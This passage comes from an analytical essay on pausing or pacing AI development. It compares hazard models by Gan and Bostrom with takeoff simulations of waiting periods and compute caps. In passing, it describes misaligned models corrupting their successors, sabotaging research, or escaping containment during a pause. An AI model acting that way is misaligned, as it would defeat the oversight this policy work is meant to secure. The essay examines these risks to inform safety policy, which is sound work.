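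If AI speeds up AI research only weakly, an early halt is less valuable, because each month of it removes less of the step hazard and there will be more chances to act later. Repeated, adjustable slowdowns work better in this case, for instance slowing before each new generation of models to test the previous one.

No one knows which case applies, so a rule that has little effect when feedback is weak is attractive. Ord mentions speed limits on capability gains as one possible restriction. In the worked example, a limit of fourfold growth a year would never slow growth if *k* were 0.8 or 1. If *k* were 1.2, the limit would start to slow growth during the second year, and the last step (100 to 1,000) would take about twenty months instead of nine. A mandatory waiting period might have a similar effect by setting a minimum generation time. Ord's result implies that such a minimum would rule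 out a vertical asymptote, but each round could still bring very large gains.

A speed limit would be hard to enforce because an inspector would have to measure the pace of progress inside a company. METR had eleven weeks of access that no outsider had been given before, and it still couldn't tell a 1.3-fold speedup from a 3-fold one. A waiting period is easier to check, since the inspector needs only dates and records of use.

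### A large but temporary speed-up

AI might also speed up research a great deal for a while and then stop adding more. With the earlier values (λ = 0.8, β = 0.6 and Greenblatt's weights), if AI makes researchers ten times as fast and then gets no more useful to them, progress at first runs about 2.8 times as fast as before. But researchers then exhaust the easier ideas sooner, and the pace gradually returns to what it was. AI software ends up about 5.4 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. If efficiency had been tripling every year, this is a one-off gain of about a year and a half of progress.

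A short burst could still be dangerous. Ord's reasons for worrying about recursive self-improvement don't require an explosion, and he uses the term even when the gains soon fizzle out. Capabilities may speed up while safety research, deliberation inside the companies and public understanding do not. Society may skip the smaller accidents it would have learned from. A misaligned model that helps to build its successors could also corrupt them in a single round. After the burst, society would have AI a year and a half ahead of its preparations, and those systems would remain dangerous.

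One of the more important unknowns is whether safety research is also speeding up. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but the company dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

Rivalry might also get worse. If a company with a three-month lead made two years' worth of progress in a year while its rivals made one year's worth, it would end the year 15 months ahead, measured at the rivals' old pace. That would give it much more room to pause alone, but it would also give it reason to think it could win outright, and its rivals reason to fear this. The lead might not last, since the rivals could speed up in the same way a year later, much as Anthropic seems to have followed OpenAI.

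Deciding on a pause is difficult because a temporary speed-up looks just like the beginning of an explosion. In the example, progress more than doubles, staff report enormous gains, and sensible forecasters bring their dates forward. Someone who called for a permanent moratorium at that point would later look foolish. A pause of a year or two would be easier to defend because it would be useful in both cases. It would give safety work a chance to catch up with a burst, or give people time to arrange something stronger before an explosion. Timing would also matter, since a pause before the burst would mostly postpone it unless people used the time to prepare, while slowing development during the burst would spread the same gains over more months and let people see the systems in between.

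## Mathematical models of when waiting is worth it

A pause gives safety researchers more time to learn, but it also exposes people to the risks of existing AI systems for longer. A simple model can show which effect is larger, depending on how dangerous the existing systems are, how much danger lies ahead, and how fast research reduces both. The timeline matters mainly because it affects how much danger is left when the pause begins.

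### The value of a month

A hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time to a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A cumulative hazard of 0.1 means a risk of about 9.5%, and a cumulative hazard of ln 4 (about 1.39) means a risk of 75%.

Suppose developers pause for *v* months. No stronger models appear, so step hazard stops, but the existing models still carry a state hazard of *h* per month. Safety researchers keep working, and what they learn reduces every hazard, present and future, at a rate of *m* per month. State hazard therefore shrinks during the pause, and over the whole pause it adds up to

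*h*(1 − e^(−*mv*))/*m*

Development then resumes along the path it would have taken anyway. Because researchers know more, the cumulative hazard still ahead falls from *H* to *H*e^(−*mv*), a saving of *H*(1 − e^(−*mv*)). The saving is larger than the added exposure if *H* is larger than *h*/*m*, so a pause reduces risk only if

*mH* > *h*

A pause is worth it only if a month of research removes more future danger than a month with the current models creates. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) derives this condition for a pause of any length. If researchers learn nothing during the pause, *m* is zero and the pause only adds exposure to danger from the current models.

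The condition doesn't depend on the length of the pause. Research shrinks *h* and *H* in the same proportion, so if the first month is worthwhile, the hundredth is too, although it achieves less. Any reason to end the pause therefore comes from something the model leaves out, such as a rival catching up, patients dying while they wait for cures, or dangers that AI safety research can't reduce.

### A year's delay on two timelines

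The following example uses invented numbers and ignores state hazard. If powerful AI arrived today, the cumulative hazard would be ln 4, which corresponds to a 75% risk of catastrophe. Every three years of safety work halves that hazard.

| | AI two years away | AI twelve years away |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a delay | 58.2% | 8.3% |
| Risk after a one-year delay | 50.0% | 6.6% |
| Reduction from one year | 8.2 points | 1.7 points |
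| Longest attainable delay | 3 months | 5 years |
| Reduction from that delay | 2.1 points | 5.6 points |

A year's delay removes about five times as much risk on the short timeline as on the long one, where a decade of research has already removed most of the risk. Even an endless delay could remove only 8.3 points on the long timeline, barely more than a one-year delay removes on the short one.

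But if people can get only three months of delay on the short timeline and five years on the long one, the long timeline offers the larger reduction. About 16 months of delay there would match the three months. So anyone who wants to concentrate on short timelines has to argue both that a month is worth more when AI is close and that either people can get more than a token delay or their own work would make a longer one possible.

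The result that a month is worth more on a short timeline assumes, among other things, that safety work is equally productive every year. Suppose instead that researchers learn something useful only from models close to the dangerous ones, and that such models exist only for the last two years before powerful AI. Then the risk is 58.2% on both timelines, since the first ten years of the long one contribute nothing. An extra year at the end removes 8.2 percentage points in either case, and five extra years remove 34. The long timeline is now the better one for a slowdown, provided that the slowdown is saved for the end. A year's delay today would achieve nothing, because it would only postpone the period when researchers can learn.

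The benefit of a delay also depends on the starting risk. If that risk is 99% instead of 75%, a one-year delay lowers it by about 4.5 percentage points on both timelines. When the risk is that high, even a large cut in the hazard hardly changes the probability of catastrophe, so the early years of research help little and later years help more. Slow research also makes the benefit similar on both timelines. If the hazard takes thirty years to halve, a one-year delay lowers the risk by a little over 0.8 points on either.

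State hazard makes a pause harder to justify on a long timeline if a longer timeline means that less danger lies ahead. In the example, *m* is about 0.019 a month. With AI two years away, *mH* is about 0.017, so a pause helps unless the current models carry a catastrophe risk of more than about 1.7% a month. With AI twelve years away, that threshold falls to about 0.17% a month.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline on delay

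Nobody has measured *m*, the rate at which safety research reduces the danger. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks what a regulator can guarantee without knowing *m*. The regulator wants to guarantee both a risk ceiling, which caps the monthly hazard of catastrophe, and a development deadline, which limits how many months late any milestone may arrive. The deadline represents the lead over a rival, which Gan treats as a fixed limit on delay.

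The model covers only takeoff, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. A company divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, between serving customers, improving its AI and doing safety research. Better AI also speeds up the development of its successors. Capability rises slowly for a year and then accelerates, so three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

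Gan sets the ceiling on the three leading companies' combined hazard at 0.0492 a month. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times before that model exists. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The companies have 30 months, because takeoff would take 18 months anyway and they are permitted 12 months of delay.

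The 2.9 months is a guess, so there may be less room than there seems to be. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum exceeds 30 months and no rule can satisfy both promises. Pausing or reordering the work doesn't help, because researchers still need the same knowledge and can't produce it any faster.

The 57% is the minimum any rule would need, and it ignores the computing power required to develop the AI. Gan also describes a workable policy, called learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, companies spend all their computing power on safety research. They then repeat the development path they would have followed at full speed, one year late. By then they have four times as much computing power, so research that would have taken half of it takes an eighth, and they can spend the rest on safety. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is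 at least 69% as productive as assumed, which is 21% above the theoretical minimum. Gan leaves open whether a better policy exists with a threshold between 57% and 69%.

| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Risk of catastrophe | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% of assumed | 75% | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 69% of assumed | 8% | 13% |
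| The same policy | 100% of assumed | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then share spare computing power with customers | 100% of assumed | 8% | 4.1% |

The fall from 75% to 8% understates the policy's effect, because full speed would be even riskier if safety research were only 69% as productive. Gan measures the 13% service loss over five years, which makes it look modest. Customers receive nothing for the first 30 months, and few companies could survive that without outside money. Even the cheaper version in the last row loses about half of the services over two years.

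Gan took the main inputs from the AI Futures Project: the 18-month takeoff, the 75% risk, the three companies and the year of permitted delay. The productivity of safety research is based on the group's judgment that a system of safety assessments would reduce the risk to 40%. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff and calculates that, for the pause to have that effect, a month of ordinary safety work must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. The ceiling also depends on the group's inputs, since Gan chose it so that a company slowing down just enough to obey it would use exactly the permitted year. The 17.2-month result therefore follows from one group's opinions and is no stronger as evidence than they are.

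The 8.3% is optimistic compared with the example with two timelines, because it means that ordinary safety work halves the hazard in about eight months, whereas the example assumed three years. At that slower pace, research would be only about 22% as productive as Gan assumes, and it would be impossible to meet both the ceiling and the deadline. A regulator who kept to the ceiling anyway would have to accept a long delay. In Gan's simulations, a company that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling needs 25 months at half the assumed productivity and 52 months at a quarter.

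The ceiling also allows a lot of risk. A constant hazard of 0.0492 a month would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe over 30 months. The risks in the table are much lower because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period and approaches it only at the end.

### Early and late pauses during takeoff

With Gan's inputs, the condition *mH* > *h* holds easily at the start of takeoff, because the first models are not very dangerous and nearly all the hazard lies ahead. A one-month pause at that point, with ordinary safety work, reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117. The reduction shrinks as takeoff proceeds, and from about month 16 a pause increases cumulative hazard, because the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. A 12-month pause at the very start, with research computing power moved to safety, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%.

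Two things could make it better to wait. Stronger models might make safety research more productive, and lessons from early models might not apply to later ones. If research becomes three times as productive over the course of takeoff, an immediate pause is still best. If half of what researchers know stops being useful over the same period, the best time to start is month 2, but the gain from waiting is negligible. If both are true, the best time to start is month 9, and the pause removes 47.9 points of risk, compared with 44.8 for an immediate one. In these cases, an immediate pause removes at most about three points less risk than a pause at the best time, which is a small difference compared with the benefit of pausing at all.

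Starting late can also let the hazard exceed the ceiling. If the ceiling were 0.15 a month and both changes applied, only pauses that began between months 13.5 and 15.8 would keep the promises. Any earlier, 12 months of research wouldn't be productive enough to protect against the final models, and any later, the hazard would already have passed the ceiling. A regulator would have about ten weeks to act, while capability was rising faster than ever.

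Surprisingly, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five points even if safety research is completely useless. The company resumes with more computing power and passes quickly through the later stages, so people spend less time with the most dangerous models. Under the same assumption, a permanent limit on research computing power raises the risk, because people spend longer with each dangerous model. The benefit of the pause depends on each advance being equally dangerous however fast it happens. If rapid advances are more dangerous, which is the usual worry about a compute overhang, the pause could have no benefit or could raise the risk.

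Gan's model starts counting time when AI automates software engineering, whether that happens in 2027 or 2040. "Early" therefore means early in takeoff, and the results don't show that pausing today would be better than pausing at that milestone. On a long timeline, researchers would presumably know more by then and need less of the 17.2 months.

### Bostrom's launch dates

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a different view of timing by counting what people lose while they wait. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and sets aside future generations, the moral status of AI systems, and other considerations he calls arcane. He showed in 2003 that the interests of future generations could in theory justify even a very long delay if it lowered the risk of extinction.

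He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at that death rate people would live for about 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching increases life expectancy as long as the risk of that is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

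The choice in practice is about when to launch. Bostrom assumes that people die at a constant rate *d*₀ of 1 in 40 per year before the launch and *d*₁ of 1 in 1,400 afterwards. The probability of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls at a rate *r* as safety work continues. The launch time that gives people the most expected years of life is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*d*₀ + *r*)/(*d*₀ − *d*₁)]

or immediately if this is negative.

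| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. A short wait is enough if research is very fast, and if it is very slow, people die of old age before it reduces the risk much.

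The formula gives the best launch date, so the length of any pause depends on when AI would otherwise be ready. Suppose the risk starts at 75% and halves every three years. The best launch date is then about nine years away. If AI would be ready in two years, this implies a seven-year pause, and if it would be ready in twelve, it implies trying to speed up development by three years. So even someone who cares only about people alive today could support a long pause if timelines are short and oppose any pause if they are long.

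These dates are probably too early, because Bostrom's constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year, or 2.5%, is too high for the near future. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day worldwide is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. An average of 40 remaining years doesn't mean that 2.5% of people die each year, since most people are at little risk now and at much greater risk decades later. With a rate of 0.8%, the eight months in the table become about eleven years, and the nine years in the example become about fourteen. Population ageing would shorten both slightly. On the twelve-year timeline, there would no longer be a reason to speed up. Many of Bostrom's other versions also discount the future at 3% a year, which makes the death rate less important.

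### A pause once the system exists

Bostrom thinks safety work will go fastest just after companies have built artificial general intelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In the version of his model that includes this speedup, the risk falls by 5% a year before the system exists, then at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years after it exists, 25% for the following year, 5% for the next five years, and 2% from then on. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best length for a pause that begins when the system is ready.

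| Time until the system exists | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | No pause | 3.6 months | 11 months | 1.3 years |

The best pause gets shorter as the timeline gets longer, for the same reason as in the two-timeline example. If risk falls by 5% a year, only about 36% of the original risk remains after twenty years. Many of the entries are 3.6 months or 1.3 years because safety progress slows down at those points in the assumed schedule, which nobody has observed in practice.

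Bostrom then also lets people choose how fast the earlier period goes. With 20 years to go, speeding up is best at every starting risk he considers, from 1% to 99%. At 50%, for example, people should build the system right away, study it for 1.3 years and launch it, almost 19 years ahead of schedule. With five years to go, speeding up is no longer best when the starting risk is 80% or more. Bostrom summarises the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he stresses that the models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

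Testing can improve on a pause of fixed length. Bostrom adds safety tests that a dangerous system is likely to fail, and lets people decide from the results whether to launch or wait. When the system is five years away, testing raises the average wait after it exists from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk, but people are still better off because they don't delay systems that are already fairly safe. Testing brings these gains only if decision-makers are willing to act on a failed test.

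Gan's results favour a pause at the beginning of takeoff, while Bostrom's favour one at the end. They differ mainly in how they treat the finished system. In Bostrom's model, an undeployed system is not dangerous, and researchers learn more from it than from any earlier system. In Gan's, the most advanced model is the most dangerous one to have, even if nobody improves it. Bostrom's timing is better if companies can keep such a system contained and secure, but waiting with it is the worst choice if it might escape or be stolen. Christiano's argument that companies can't yet protect their models therefore counts strongly against relying on a late pause.

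A late pause may also be harder to achieve. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* points out that human-level AI would be so valuable that people would be much more tempted to continue than they are today. Katja Grace's *AI pause the case for ASAP* adds that people can't stop the moment they decide to, and AI would become more dangerous while they were trying. Bostrom's calculations assume that whoever has the system can hold it back for as long as they like. If a late pause had only a one-in-three chance of happening, a certain early pause that achieved half as much would be better.

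### Lives lost while medicine waits

A year's delay could lose at most 62 million lives, the number of people who die each year, since even superintelligence couldn't end all death on the day it arrived. In the two-timeline example, a year's delay on the short timeline raises the survival chances of about 8 billion people by 8.2 percentage points, which saves some 650 million lives in expectation. On the long timeline it saves about 130 million, only twice the most it could lose. A five-year delay on the long timeline would save about 450 million lives in expectation but could lose as many as 310 million. For people alive today, the case for delay is therefore strong on the short timeline and fairly weak on the long one.

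How much someone loses by waiting also depends on their age and health. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a dangerous launch and may not live to see a safer one. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore favours an earlier launch. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58, so he would have more to gain than most people from an early launch if he thought it would go well.

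Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that nobody has to choose between taking the benefits now and never having them, and that rushing won't deliver any cures if it kills everyone. This is a good reply to Bostrom's opening comparison of launching now with never launching, but a weaker reply to his later models, which allow for a safer launch after a delay. In those models, Bostrom differs from Yudkowsky and Soares on how likely a rushed launch is to kill everyone.

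### Other catastrophes in the meantime

A pause also prolongs exposure to wars, pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might help to prevent. AI safety research doesn't reduce these dangers, so at some point another month of it is no longer worth the wait. If the combined hazard from these dangers is *b*, the best length for a pause is ln(*mH*/*b*)/*m*, or zero if that is negative.

Suppose *b* is 0.5% a year, and that powerful AI would end these dangers if it went well. In the two-timeline example, the best pause is about 16 years if AI is two years away and 6 years if it is twelve years away. Either way, AI arrives 18 years from now with a remaining risk of about 2%. As in Bostrom's formula, steady safety progress leads to a fixed arrival date, and the timeline determines how much of the wait has to be a deliberate pause. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021)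 similarly compares background risk with the risk of deployment. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

Nobody expects a 16-year delay when AI is two years away. On a short timeline, the achievable pause would last only months and end long before the risk of other catastrophes became a reason to stop it. On a long timeline, a pause of several years could last long enough for that risk to justify ending it, especially if *b* is higher than 0.5% because weaker AI systems have made war or engineered pandemics more likely.

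### Money and growth

Pausing could also cause investment in AI to collapse, and wolajacy predicts an AI winter. This would especially affect Gan's learn-then-replay policy, which relies on computing power quadrupling during the year of learning. Gan assumes this growth would happen under any rule, but investors might not pay for new chips at companies that had stopped improving their products and, in the policy's strictest version, stopped serving customers too.

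The policy would still work if computing power grew more slowly. In a version of the model with only state hazard, the productivity the policy needs is about 3% above the theoretical minimum if computing power doubles every six months, and 17% above if it doesn't grow. With slower growth, the companies would have less computing power to spare for safety research and customers. A collapse that also closed the companies' safety teams would do much more damage, because *m* would fall towards zero and the pause would no longer reduce the risk.

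*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. According to simple growth models, AI that can replace human labour would raise economic growth tenfold or more, so stopping it would remove the source of nearly all growth. This argument is stronger against a pause after AI has taken over much of the economy than against one now. If AI still contributes little to growth, a month's pause sacrifices little current output, although it delays everything that would have followed. A later pause would also face more opposition from people who have come to depend on AI.

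### Pauses that never end

Bostrom worries that a short pause could turn into a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. On each planned launch date, it may seem sensible to wait a little longer. Those in charge may also always be healthy and comfortable enough to prefer waiting, even though others are dying in the meantime. He thinks competition among several developers would probably prevent this, and is more concerned about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide powers.

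The two-timeline example shows how large the risk of a permanent pause would have to be to outweigh the benefits of a one-year pause. Suppose that never building powerful AI would be as bad as a catastrophe, which is an extreme assumption. On the short timeline, the pause raises the chance of a good outcome from 41.8% to 50%, so it is worthwhile if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 16%. On the long timeline, it raises the chance of a good outcome only from 91.7% to 93.4%, so the chance that it becomes permanent must be below about 1.8%. Anyone who fears a permanent ban therefore has much more reason to oppose a pause on a long timeline. If a permanent ban would be only half as bad as a catastrophe, the limit on the long timeline rises to about 3.8%. On the short timeline, the pause would then be worthwhile however likely it is to become permanent, because a ban would be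 no worse than the 50% chance of catastrophe that remains after the pause.

Grace replies that people wouldn't forget about something so valuable. That value is a good reason to expect pressure to restart, and it also makes a pause hard to get in the first place. Critics who think governments could never resist building AI therefore have little reason to worry that governments would refuse to build it forever. Her reply is less reassuring about a strictly enforced worldwide moratorium, because a few governments might be able to block a restart that most people wanted. A pause with a fixed end date is safer in this respect.

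In *AI pause the case for ASAP*, Grace also argues that pausing once would make people much more likely to pause again when they needed to. If so, a short pause could be worth more than its direct reduction in risk, and people who fear a permanent ban would have less need to demand a long pause the first time.

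## Simulations of specific pacing rules

Gan and Bostrom assume that somebody can delay AI by a chosen number of months. A real rule restricts something more specific, such as which model a company may use for research, and the delay depends on how much work the company can still do. The AI Futures Project has simulated several proposed rules with its takeoff model. In the model, the waiting periods that Amodei suggested in November 2026 delayed AI by a few weeks to a few months, well short of the extra year or two that he hopes pacing could provide.

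### How the takeoff model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates research at a leading AI company. Its main inputs are projections of the company's computing power and human workforce. The company uses its chips to train models and run experiments. Better software gets more out of the same chips, so the modellers combine training compute and software efficiency into one quantity, effective compute. As effective compute grows, the AI gets better at research and improves the software faster.

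The AI contributes through its coding ability, which determines how quickly the company can set up an experiment, and its research taste, which determines how much the company learns from each one. Faster coding matters less as takeoff goes on, because the company runs short of chips for experiments.

The model's milestones include the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher, which makes the company's human researchers unnecessary. The next milestone is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could do nearly all white-collar work. Superintelligence exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional. The modellers derive the last two milestones only roughly, from the AI's research ability.

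Many of the settings are guesses, so the group runs the model many times with different values. Some runs go from automated research to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration stops until more chips arrive. In the median case of the December 2025 version, better research taste alone could not sustain the acceleration, because each doubling of research speed would have taken 20% longer than the last. In 38% of runs, each doubling took less time than the last.

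The modellers test a policy by adding a restriction from a chosen date and measuring how much later the milestones arrive. A waiting period requires any AI that helps with research to be at least a set number of days old. A cap reduces the computing power available for research.

### What the simulations found

Lifland assumed that the waiting period would begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous. His figures are medians of wide distributions. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) measured the delay to superintelligence using the same group's latest takeoff model.

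| Rule | Modelled by | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Lifland | TED-AI | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day waiting period | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Lifland | TED-AI | About 4 weeks |
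| 14-day waiting period | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |

Gould and Bostock's delays are longer mainly because superintelligence comes later than Lifland's milestones, so the rule applies for longer. With a 14-day wait, the delay grows across successive milestones from about two weeks to four, then to just over five. The two sets of results are consistent, but they come from the same model, so their agreement is not evidence that the model is right.

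### Why the delays are so short

Gould and Bostock explain that the company continues its research during a waiting period, using the best model it has already deployed, which is only slightly behind the new one.

Suppose the new model would make research four times as fast as it would be without AI, and the previous model makes it 3.5 times as fast. If the company waits 60 days to use the new model, it does 210 days' worth of unaided research in that time instead of 240. It then needs seven and a half days with the new model to make up the missing 30 days' worth, so the wait delays its research by that long. If research were twice as fast with the new model as with the previous one, the delay would be 30 days.

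These delays add up only if the rule applies to each new model. If ten models in a row each sped up research by the same proportion as in the first example, research would become 3.8 times as fast and the delays would total 75 days. If the rule covered only one of the ten, the delay would be about a week. Later in takeoff, better models may appear more often than once every 60 days. The company then has to work with a model two or three steps behind the best, so it loses more progress for each day it waits. This is probably why the simulated delay grows so much between the superhuman researcher and TED-AI.

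The wording of a rule therefore matters a great deal. Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities". If inspectors compared each model only with the one just before it, a company could avoid the rule by improving its AI in small steps. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait, so that small steps eventually add up to a covered model. The wait would start when the developer files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor. Training could continue during the wait, partly because blocking it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

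Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a simpler calculation. If AI that nobody can stop is six model generations away, waiting 14 days for each one delays that AI by 84 days. He assumes that no progress happens during the waits, which he calls optimistic. The simulations suggest that it is, since they give less than half as much delay.

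Postponing one pretraining run achieves even less if other research continues. In most of the model's simulations, better software accounts for more than half of the progress towards advanced AI, and the company can keep improving its software during the delay. When the training run starts, it benefits from six more weeks of research.

### Caps on research compute

A cap on research compute slows research from the first day, however good the available models are. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing power that a company spends on improving capabilities. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. This is about three times the delay that Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait, though the two delays are measured to different endpoints.

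A rough calculation supports the estimate. In Larsen and Dean's example of an unrestricted company, capability research takes 64% of computing power. Under Greenblatt's rule, research speed scales with compute to the power 0.45, so cutting that share to 15% would slow research to about 52% of its original speed. A year's research would take almost two years. The slowdown would be greater if the company also had fewer chips for running its AI researchers, and smaller if it kept buying chips.

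Growth in computing power also limits how long the delay can be. If a company's total computing power triples every year, then in about 16 months 15% of the total will equal 64% of today's total. The capped company therefore always has the research compute it would have had about 16 months earlier without the cap, so it can't fall more than about 16 months behind. A longer delay would require a cap that keeps tightening, or limits on buying chips.

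elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a post from members of the AI Futures Project, tentatively rates caps as similar to waiting periods or slightly better. Caps slow research immediately, while waiting periods have longer-term and structural benefits. They would ideally combine the two, but think the difference is small enough that supporters should push for whichever is much more feasible. One benefit of a waiting period doesn't show up in the dates. As Lifland and colleagues point out in their proposals for the US government, it postpones the time when an AI is capable of sabotaging research or training its successor to share its own aims. They suggested a lag of nine months, several times longer than Amodei's.

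A cap needs a definition of capability research. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and admit that many cases are borderline. A company would log all its computing jobs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and outside auditors would check them. Larsen and Dean think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company with a 15% cap might be using 21%, and its research would be about 16% faster than the rule intends.

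Waiting periods may be harder to enforce than they look, because a company could break the rule by running the new model on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, therefore argues that waiting periods need the same accounting of computing power as caps do. If he is right, most of the work of setting up one rule would also serve the other.

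The effect of a pacing rule also depends on where the freed computing power goes. In Larsen and Dean's example of a slowed company, the customers' share rises from 19% to 51%, while the share for research that doesn't advance capabilities rises only from 4% to 11%. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) instead simulates companies moving computing power from customers to safety research and leaving capability research unchanged. AI arrives no later, but the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. With the same limit on what customers lose, the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point. So a rule that doesn't delay AI can still reduce risk substantially, if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

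### Rules that depend on a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under a rule based on safety cases, a company may advance only while independent assessors accept that the risk is below some limit. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a limit of 1% existential risk per month, which is much stricter than Gan's ceiling of about 5%.

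They consider this the best kind of rule if regulators can carry it out well. It would reward companies for agreeing on safer methods, even ones that are ten times less efficient. It would also let AI advance when there was good evidence that doing so was safe, whereas a waiting period delays harmless models for as long as dangerous ones.

No simulation can give a fixed delay for such a rule, because the delay lasts until the evidence is good enough. The rule would halt development indefinitely if assessors were honest and strict and nobody knew how to align a more capable model, but it would cause no delay if assessors were lenient. Lifland accepts that regulators can't avoid contested judgments, given how little anyone knows about measuring these risks. His group advises against relying on safety cases to pace AI now, and worries that a subjective standard gives more scope to a malicious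 or incompetent government.

The choice of pacing rule depends heavily on the timeline. With a one-year timeline, regulators have to restrict things they can already count, such as days and chips. With a ten-year timeline, they could use simpler rules while they develop risk assessment, and then replace those rules with safety cases.

### The same rules in a slower takeoff

The published medians combine fast and slow takeoffs, so they don't show how the delay depends on takeoff speed. The following estimate is reasoning from the mechanism, not a result from the AI Futures Project's model. It uses the earlier growth equation with *k* = 1, so that capability grows exponentially. Under a waiting period of length *w*, research at time *t* depends on the AI that existed at time *t* − *w*:

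d*A*/d*t* = *cA*(*t* − *w*)

The table shows how much later capability reaches ten times its starting level.

| Waiting period | Takeoff that would last one year | Takeoff that would last ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 30 days | 32 days |
| 60 days | 113 days | 135 days |
| 9 months | 12 months | 19 months |

The short waits gain almost the same number of days in a slow takeoff as in a fast one. In a slow takeoff, the AI improves much less during each wait, but the rule applies for ten times as long. The total delay approaches the waiting period multiplied by the natural logarithm of the overall growth. For tenfold growth, that logarithm is 2.3. In a fast takeoff, the total delay is less than this, and the shortfall is larger for longer waits. The published results have the same pattern. Gould and Bostock's 14-day wait gained 2.6 days for each day of waiting, and their 60-day wait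 gained 2.1.

A day of delay is worth more in a faster takeoff, however. A 60-day wait makes the one-year takeoff almost a third longer but the ten-year takeoff only about 4% longer, and researchers in the ten-year takeoff already have years to study each level of capability. The delay is also shorter if takeoff is slow because AI never speeds up research much. If the overall speed-up is only twofold, a 60-day wait adds at most about 42 days.

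A cap can gain more months in a slow takeoff, particularly if chip supply is also growing slowly. If total computing power grew 50% a year instead of tripling, the same cut from 64% to 15% could put a company up to about three and a half years behind. But a cap also holds back research that isn't dangerous yet. Someone unsure about the timeline therefore has good reason to start with a waiting period, which delays little while AI is improving slowly. A government that waited for progress to accelerate before adopting the rule would lose the delay that could have built up by then.

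### Weaknesses of the model

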